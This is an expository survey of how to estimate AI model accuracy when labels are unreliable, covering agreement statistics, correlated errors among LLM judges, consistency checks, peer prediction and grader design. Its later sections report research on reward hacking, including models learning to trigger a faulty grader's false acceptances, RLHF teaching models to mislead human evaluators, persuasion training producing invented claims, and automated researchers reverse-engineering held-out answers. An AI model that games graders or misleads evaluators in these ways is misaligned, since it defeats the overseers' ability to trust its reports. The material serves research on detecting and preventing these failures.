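Sometimes the evidence needed to settle a disagreement is missing. Clouds hid the water in the satellite images behind Randall and Heisenberg's flood maps, so looking again would not reveal it. The dataset also came without the images, so most users could not check them at all. Randall and Heisenberg instead made the scoring coarser by dividing the map into squares of 256 by 256 pixels and counting a square as flooded if at least 2.5% of it was. The model's measured precision rose from 0.52 to 0.80. This method needs no reviewers, but it also doesn't penalize a model for putting the water in the wrong part of a square.

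In other cases the evidence is available, but the experts are not good enough at interpreting it. In the 1,000 cases, the labels are right on 135 of the 220 disagreements (61.4%). A panel of experts that is right less often than that on these disagreements makes the labels worse.

As the model improves, a panel must be more accurate to be worth consulting. If the model is 98% accurate and the labels are still 90% accurate, with independent errors, they disagree on 116 of every 1,000 cases, and the model is right on 98 of those. The panel therefore has to be right more than 84.5% of the time to do better than always accepting the model's answer. Disagreements are also likely to be hard cases, so experts who are right 95% of the time on ordinary questions may not reach that level. A developer without the true answers cannot calculate these percentages, and so may not notice when the panel has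 stopped helping.

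## Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

When no panel can settle the disagreements between a model and its labels, a developer can still get some evidence about accuracy from how often several imperfect sources agree, from contradictions between answers, from checks that need no label, and from how well one answer predicts another. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the trusted label, and most assume that the sources do not make the same mistakes.

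### Three imperfect sources

Suppose a set of labels, a model and a volunteer each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and nobody knows how accurate any of them is. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of any two of these sources. Assume that their errors are independent and equally common whether the true answer is yes or no. By the earlier formula for a model's score against its labels, the two sources agree on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions. They disagree on the remaining share, p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. Subtracting the second share from the first and factoring gives

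agreement − disagreement = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The developer can measure the left side without knowing any true answers. The term 2p − 1 on the right is a source's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect source. Two sources give only one equation with two unknowns, so the developer needs a third source, which brings the total to three equations with three unknowns.

| Pair | Agreement | Agreement minus disagreement |
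|---|---|---|
| Label and model | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Label and volunteer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Model and volunteer | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Multiplying the two differences that involve the model and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, which is the square of the model's edge. The edge is therefore 0.9, so the model is 95% accurate. The label's edge is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, so the labels are 90% accurate. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for the volunteer. The model is more accurate than its labels, although it agrees with them only 86% of the time.

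The equations would also hold if all three sources were worse than chance by the same amounts, so the developer has to assume that at least one of them is better than chance.

Although the volunteer is less accurate than both the model and the labels, they can still show which of the two is better. The model's edge divided by the label's edge is 0.54/0.48, so the more accurate of the two is the one the volunteer agrees with more often. But the volunteer has to be clearly better than chance. If the volunteer were right only 55% of the time, the two differences would be 0.09 and 0.08, and with 1,000 questions each would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the gap between them.

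### When the third source shares the model's errors

If the third source is another AI model, errors it shares with the first model can make the first model appear more accurate than the labels when it is actually less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the labels are 90% accurate and the model is 85% accurate. If the second AI model were 80% accurate and the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 30 cases. If they were instead both wrong on 60, because they learned some of the same misconceptions, they would agree on 77% of the cases instead of 71%, and the calculation would give the first model an accuracy of 89.7% and the labels 85.3%.

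The three agreement rates don't reveal the problem here, because solving for the three unknowns uses all three equations. Extreme cases can produce an impossible accuracy above 100%, but this one doesn't. A fourth source makes it possible to test the assumptions. If they hold, the difference for sources 1 and 2 times the difference for sources 3 and 4 should equal the difference for 1 and 3 times the difference for 2 and 4, because each result is the product of all four edges. If the two results are clearly unequal, the assumptions are wrong.

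Equal products do not prove that the estimates are right. If all four sources follow a popular belief and deviate from it independently, the equations will still fit perfectly, but the estimates will measure how closely each source matches that belief.

### Different error rates for yes and no

The assumption that errors are equally common for both answers often fails too. Annotators who cannot see through cloud will miss some floods but will rarely mark dry land as flooded. Dawid and Skene proposed a more general method in 1979, which gives every source its own table of error rates for each true answer. It works in four steps:

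1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with the guesses.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result includes a soft label for every case. Suppose the accuracies are those from the first example, yes and no are equally common, and the model and the volunteer answer yes while the label is no. The probability of yes is (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1)/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 89%. If the volunteer answers no instead, the probability falls to 35%, because two weaker sources that agree outweigh the most accurate one.

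Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two sources can be enough if they judge two populations with different shares of true yeses, such as a badly flooded region and a mostly dry one. In each region, the label and the model produce four combinations of answers. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so each region gives three free numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for the label, two for the model, and the share of flooded land in each region. The method assumes the error rates are the same in both regions, so it would fail if one region were cloudier. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it also assumes the sources' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

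### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers often use several language models as judges and treat their agreement as strong evidence. Kohli (2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators.

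The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

More judges of this kind would add little, because the effective number of independent judges cannot rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

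Some of the 51 could be correct deviations from the human majority, since the sentences are often ambiguous. But the result was almost the same on a task with more definite answers. When choosing the better of two replies, nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not solve the problem. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main task, below a simple majority vote. Its best result, on another dataset, closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

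Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If the only sources were three judges with 92% accuracy and this error correlation, any two would agree on about 93.5% of cases, and the three-source calculation would put their accuracy at about 97%, missing more than half of their errors.

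Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Mixing models of different strength worked better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. A majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%. So the best panel for answering questions may not be the best for estimating accuracy, where a weak judge with different errors can be more useful than a strong one that repeats the other judges' errors.

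A low average correlation does not guarantee a reliable majority vote either. If a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average can fall while the vote gets worse. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which still requires some true answers.

### Contradictions as proof of error

A single model's answers can also reveal mistakes if they contradict one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning. The team gave the program 200,000 such positions and several rotated or mirrored versions of each. Its evaluations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, varied by more than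 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In another test, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at 0%. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and an amateur can see this without knowing which.

The same approach works on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%. GPT-4's forecasts missed 100% by more than 20 points for 10.9% of question pairs. In a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

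Consistent answers don't prove that a model is accurate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each phrased in two ways, and contradicts itself on 40 of them. At least 40 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 98%. It could still be far lower, because the model doesn't contradict itself when it gives the same wrong answer both times. To show that a model is better than its labels, a developer needs a lower limit on its accuracy, and consistency checks provide only upper limits.

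Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite, the share of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate of large differences between its answers to reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Choosing labels that fit together

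*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses consistency to create labels instead of testing them. Its method looks for the set of labels with the highest score, where

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

and α sets the balance between the two parts. A pretrained model supplies the probabilities. The search starts from a few examples, typically eight, with random labels, and then repeats these steps:

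1. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the other labels.
2. It fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem both labelled correct.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The penalty for contradictions matters because a set in which every label is "true" is very easy to predict. Without it, the search almost always ended with every label "true" on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better of two replies.

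The method slightly outperformed crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca, with 68.0% accuracy against 65.5%. The test labels were the majority choice of four people. The gain over human labels was larger on a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% with its own labels, the same as with the true labels. The true labels came from what the bloggers had said about themselves.

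The team also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on self-generated labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained with self-generated labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so this comparison does not show which was more often right.

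The method can find only distinctions that are already salient to the model. When the researchers labelled poems as better if they mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

Later work found that much of its success came from simpler causes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave a model a few examples with random labels, which at least made the task and the answer format clear. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples and removing contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

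True labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the original method at the larger size. They also found that the original method's rule for contradictions on TruthfulQA used the true labels to decide which answers belonged together, which may have inflated its TruthfulQA result.

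When the team tried to reproduce the method on Alpaca, the accuracy of the generated labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The team could identify the best stopping point only because it had the true labels.

The most worrying failures occur when something other than truth stands out in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models whether public statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On arithmetic problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic.

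These results fit a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which proves that making a model's outputs more coherent improves them when its pretrained beliefs already closely approximate how the data are generated. If a model has learned a widespread misconception, the most coherent labels may repeat it. Canavan and colleagues warn that this failure could go unnoticed in deployment, where there would be no true labels to check against.

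### Proofs, programs and forecasts

Some tasks allow a check that does not depend on the stored answer. For example, biopsy and follow-up can show whether a mammogram was read correctly. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a model that disagrees with an answer key can prove that its own answer is right.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Suppose the person or model translating the Sasha problem subtracts the 6 points from Sasha's first-game score instead of Julie's. Lean would then accept a proof that the total is 22, although the correct total is 18. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others impossible to prove.

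Formal proofs can make up for many missing labels. Gupta and Joshi started with majority-vote rewards and used Lean to check the winning answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried, but not what it does on other inputs or whether the expected outputs are what the user wanted. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Errors were also found in 11% of the reference solutions.

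Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Suppose experts give each of 100 similar events a 60% chance, a model gives each an 80% chance, and 78 happen. A common score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. The experts score 0.78 × 0.4² + 0.22 × 0.6² = 0.204, and the model scores 0.78 × 0.2² + 0.22 × 0.8² = 0.172. Training the model to match the experts would have penalized it for the better forecast.

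One event would not have been enough to tell, because the experts score better on each of the 22 events that did not happen. Outcomes also don't show whether the model's reasons were sound, and they may take years to arrive. Some outcomes are never observed. If a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed it. Fluri and colleagues note that a forecast can also change the event. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

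### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict someone else's answer. Economists developed it for surveys and reviews that nobody can check. Prelec published an early version, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described the peer-prediction method in 2005. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models with three roles. A *source* gives an answer, a *target* gives another answer to the same question, and an *expert* predicts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

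log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The model and the volunteer from the first example can serve as source and target. The model is right 95% of the time and the volunteer 80%, so they agree on 77% of the questions. If yes and no are equally common, the expert first gives each possible answer from the volunteer a probability of 50%. After seeing the model's answer, it gives a probability of 77% that the volunteer's answer is the same. The model scores ln(0.77/0.5) = 0.43 when they agree and ln(0.23/0.5) = −0.78 when they disagree.

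| What the model reports | How often the volunteer agrees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest answer | 77% | 0.15 |
| Always yes | 50% | −0.17 |
| The opposite of its honest answer | 23% | −0.50 |

Honest reporting scores highest even though nobody knows the true answers, and more accurate sources score higher. The labels agree with the volunteer on 74% of the questions and would average 0.12 if the expert knew that rate, so peer prediction would correctly rank the model above its labels.

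Qiu and colleagues prove that, when all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. The proof assumes that participants can base their reports only on their own answers, but in practice they could coordinate on something irrelevant. If the model and the volunteer both said yes whenever the question had an even number of words, they would always agree. Once the expert learned the pattern, each report would earn ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, more than four times the reward for honesty. Sources that share a misconception benefit in the same way without colluding, because a shared mistake predicts another person's answer as well as a shared truth does.

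In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The answers came from four copies of the model, one instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy that the first had removed, and it worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The experiment restored knowledge the model already had, so it does not show that peer prediction can make a model more accurate than its labels.

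Using a small expert may have helped. A weak expert relies more on the source than one that can work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and lowers the source's score more. In a test with several participant models, the correlation between scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, meaning the larger expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert on a small set of questions with known answers.

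Results also varied by subject. Averaged over each topic, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56).

Peer prediction failed when too many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

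## When crediting deviations rewards wrong answers

Votes, proofs and peer prediction can all suggest that a model is right where its label is wrong. A developer can act on that evidence by adding a second grader, which checks outputs that disagree with the label and may overrule the label. The second grader will credit some correct deviations, but also some wrong ones.

### The overturning condition

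Let d be the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Let s be the share of these correct deviations that the second grader recognizes, and f the share of wrong deviations that it accepts. Without a second grader, no disagreement earns credit, so the reward is wrong in a share d of them. With one, the reward is wrong when the grader misses a correct deviation, which happens in a share d(1 − s), or accepts a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − d)f. The total is lower than d only if

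ds > (1 − d)f.

In words, the model must be right in more than half of the cases where the second grader overturns the label.

The table applies this to 1,000 disagreements, with s at 90% and f at 5%. The value of d for COCO comes from Penquitt and colleagues' test of unmatched detections, and the value for mathematics comes from Xu and colleagues' audit of rejected answers.

| | All unmatched detections on COCO | Rejected mathematics answers |
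|---|---|---|
| Share in which the model is right (d) | 2% | 38.5% |
| Correct deviations credited | 18 of 20 | about 347 of 385 |
| Wrong deviations credited | 49 of 980 | about 31 of 615 |
| Wrong rewards without a second grader | 20 | 385 |
| Wrong rewards with a second grader | 51 | about 69 |
| Overturning helps if f is below | 1.8% | 56% |

The same second grader makes the reward much more accurate in mathematics but less accurate on COCO, where wrong deviations outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1.

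The mathematics case is also easier to judge. Xu and colleagues' second grader is a small language model that takes the question, the stored answer and the model's answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. If the stored answer is wrong, that comparison does not help, and the second grader has to work out the true answer some other way.

A developer can raise d by sending only some disagreements to the second grader. Among COCO detections above the best confidence cut-off, 37.9% pointed to a label error, which would allow an f of up to 55%. Finding that cut-off requires a set of detections already checked by people.

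### Why equal weights are too kind

When a grader accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common. A model whose correct answer is rejected can often learn to present it in a way that earns credit. The condition does not account for this difference, because it treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally harmful.

Suppose the second grader for mathematics wrongly accepts only one kind of mistake. Of the 615 wrong deviations, 60 are of that kind, so f is about 10%, well below the limit. Training then makes this mistake ten times as common, partly in place of answers that used to match the key. There are now 600 of these mistakes, 555 other wrong deviations and still 385 correct ones, so d has fallen from 38.5% to 25% and f has risen from about 10% to 52%. The second grader now credits 600 wrong answers and about 347 correct ones, although it grades each answer as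 it did before.

A developer can leave a margin by counting each false acceptance as equal to c false rejections, which changes the condition to ds > c(1 − d)f. With c = 5, the limit on f drops from 56% to 11% for the mathematics answers and from 1.8% to 0.4% for COCO. But no fixed margin is enough if f keeps rising.

Using the model to check its own deviations is especially risky. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken self-check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. If a model recognized 90% of its correct answers, at that ratio it would also accept about 86% of its wrong ones. Training can make self-checks worse. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before training on preferences between answers, but only about 45% afterwards.

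### Delay, plateau or collapse

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy abilities it already had.

Wrong acceptances do much less damage when the model cannot trigger them. In one study in the survey, faulty program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. In another, researchers planted eight biases in graders. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

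In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the difference by deliberately adding faults to a grader. They trained two models on sums with decimals so they could check every answer. With a perfect grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

- **Delay:** When the grader refused correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader.
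- **Plateau:** When the grader accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, so improvement stopped.
- **Collapse:** When the grader accepted any output with a feature that tended to accompany bad work, one model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi. A different feature, which tended to accompany sound work, left accuracy at 64.3%.

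Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen by calculating a feature's *conditional advantage*. They score the rollouts with a perfect grader, compute the advantages as usual, and average them over the outputs that have the feature. If the average is negative and the feature is common at the start, rewarding it reinforces bad work and training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, the model keeps some of its ability but tends to stop improving. A rare feature with a negative average usually disappears before it can do harm.

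The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halves the range of wrong answers that earn credit, so the grader makes fewer false acceptances at first. But this led to worse results than accepting near misses on both sides, apparently because it trained the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

### Error rates measured during training

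Language-model graders also become less reliable as a model trains against them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria the model had newly earned credit for were ones that three stronger models all judged unmet.

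| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These credits are for individual criteria, not overturned labels, but the same arithmetic applies. In medicine, most of the weaker grader's new credits were correct at first, but most were wrong by the end. On HealthBench, the model trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

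Using a stronger grader did not fix the criteria. Judges who saw the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the stronger grader, and factual accuracy was among the qualities that declined.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers and train on the judgements. Approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. After training, a panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, although acceptance required all three to agree. Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only 9 to 13 points when the model could reason first.

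The problem does not always appear. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers from each training run was actually correct. The grader's average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap between them did not widen. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared several graders with people on 200 answers to factual questions, half from before training and half from after it. No grader accepted an answer that people had rejected, although a sample of that size could easily miss a false-acceptance rate of a few percent.

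A grader's accuracy before training is therefore a weak predictor of how much a model will improve when trained with it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they didn't count errors that theory predicts are harmless.

### The dispute over training on human approval

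Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then trains a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the language model could get more approval without becoming more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened. The model either answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, or wrote programs. For the programs, a simple automatic test stood in for human approval during training. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

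| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | rose from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | rose from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | rose by 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. In the terms of the overturning condition, training had raised f without raising d.

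The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reanalyzes the result and attributes much of the effect to flaws in the setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models were not given the stories. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

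The reanalysis repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time with the full stories, a newer language model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to 50%. With the newer model but the stories cut again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. Missing information therefore explains most of the failure to improve, though not every difference between the experiments.

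Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate and realistic, because people who judge long answers often lack the time to check the source. The reanalysis team counters that the paper never mentioned these limits and presented its setup as standard practice. The team accepts that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and says this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

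The reanalysis is convincing about correctness, at least for the setting it tested. It did not repeat the human study, so it does not show whether people would accept more of the remaining 28% of answers that were wrong. It also did not retest the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problems.

Newer work supports the general concern but does not settle this point. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for changing a listener's belief made up more false claims as training went on. This result shows how models respond to an incentive to persuade, but not how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

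*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence, although the grader was a model and not a person. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could see the whole problem and solution. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. So a grader can become less reliable even when no evidence is hidden from it. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with human graders who have all the information they need.

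### Requiring evidence that the grader can check

A developer can overturn a label only when the model supplies evidence the grader can verify, such as a proof, a failing test or the location of a tumour. This usually lowers s, because some correct deviations come without such evidence, but it can lower f much more. On COCO, a second grader with s at 90% and f at 5% makes the reward less accurate. One with s at 50% and f at 0.5% makes it more accurate, because it credits ten correct deviations and about five wrong ones per 1,000 disagreements.

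The evidence helps only if someone checks it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer with invented sources looks the same as a properly sourced one until someone looks up the sources, and that training pipelines usually skip this expensive step. The evidence must also be enough to settle the question. *OSReward* (2026) examined judges that saw only the last five screenshots of a computer task. On tasks of more than 16 steps, where those screenshots could not confirm success, false acceptances rose from 20% to 37%.

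Where no such evidence exists, the grader can solve the problem itself before considering the model's answer. In Zhou's tests, a judge that could see the answer while recomputing it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. But such a grader can confirm only the answers it can find itself. If it can solve 30% of the problems on which the model correctly deviates, s cannot exceed 30%, and s falls further as the model improves relative to the grader.

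Kenton and colleagues instead trained the model to criticize its own solutions, so the judge read an argument against each one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critiques and 77.3% for training on true answers, and stayed near its peak for much longer. But the critiques had to be limited to 150 words or fewer, because without a limit the model wrote longer ones that led the judge to reject almost every solution.

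### Audits and held-out cases

Experts can audit a random sample of the deviations that the second grader accepted. This estimates how often overturning is right, without separate figures for d, s and f. If 30 of 100 audited deviations are wrong, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, so overturning still helps on balance. The experts should not know that the grader accepted the answers, since panels tend to favour a proposal they are shown.

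Audits can also catch a new kind of mistake while it is still uncommon. A random sample of 50 accepted deviations will almost certainly include an example if the mistake makes up 10% of them, but the chance falls to about 40% if it makes up 1%. Auditing only accepted deviations gives no information about s, so some rejected ones need checking too.

Trusted checks can also serve as rewards. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on every other step. In most cases, the models still learned to trigger the faulty grader and combined the trigger with correct work.

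Developers can decide when to stop training by testing the model on a set of adjudicated cases held out from training. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, but the models trained by the weaker grader performed best midway through, so a developer who watched only the reward would have kept a worse model. The held-out set becomes less reliable if developers or their tools consult it too often, as when Anthropic's automated researchers worked out individual answers from changes in their score.

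A developer can use the same cases to re-measure d and f as the model changes. Suppose the current model deviates from the original labels on 200 of 2,000 adjudicated cases, and 77 of these deviations are right. The developer can estimate f to within about seven percentage points from the second grader's verdicts on the other 123. If d were 2%, only four of the 200 deviations would be right, far too few to estimate s. The cases also need to be as difficult as those on which the model deviates in training, or the estimate of f will be too low.

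Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They measured how much less probable a good answer became when they hid the grading criteria from the model. This gap closely tracked the score from the three stronger models, and it was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak.

These safeguards have had little testing. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models.

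### The case for a strict grader

Some researchers would rather accept false rejections than let a second grader overturn labels. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and had a J of 0.90. The rule-based checker is better here even if both kinds of error count equally, and it leaves the model nothing to exploit.

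A strict grader can do surprisingly little harm. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every answer in English, almost every correct answer failed at first, yet accuracy still improved once the models found a way around the rule. Gupta and Joshi describe a disagreement over how strict graders should be. One study in their survey advises developers to prioritize avoiding false acceptances, while Rad and colleagues advise maximizing J, which would favour a more lenient grader if it accepted enough additional correct answers.

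False rejections do more harm when they cover a whole subject, because the model then learns nothing about it. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of false rejections came from automatically written graders that rejected every output on their task. Developers can easily find such graders by looking for tasks on which nothing ever passes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a grader was biased against certain kinds of correct answer and the trained model learned to withhold those answers even though it was capable of giving them. Using a panel of graders did not remove the effect.

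A strict grader also leaves wrong keys in place, so training still rewards the model whenever it makes the same mistake as the key. If the second grader judges a key doubtful but cannot prove it wrong, the developer can drop the question from training, much as the lung-nodule contest gave neither credit nor penalty where its radiologists were split. A wrong deviation can then escape a penalty but never earn a reward, so the model gains much less by misleading the second grader.
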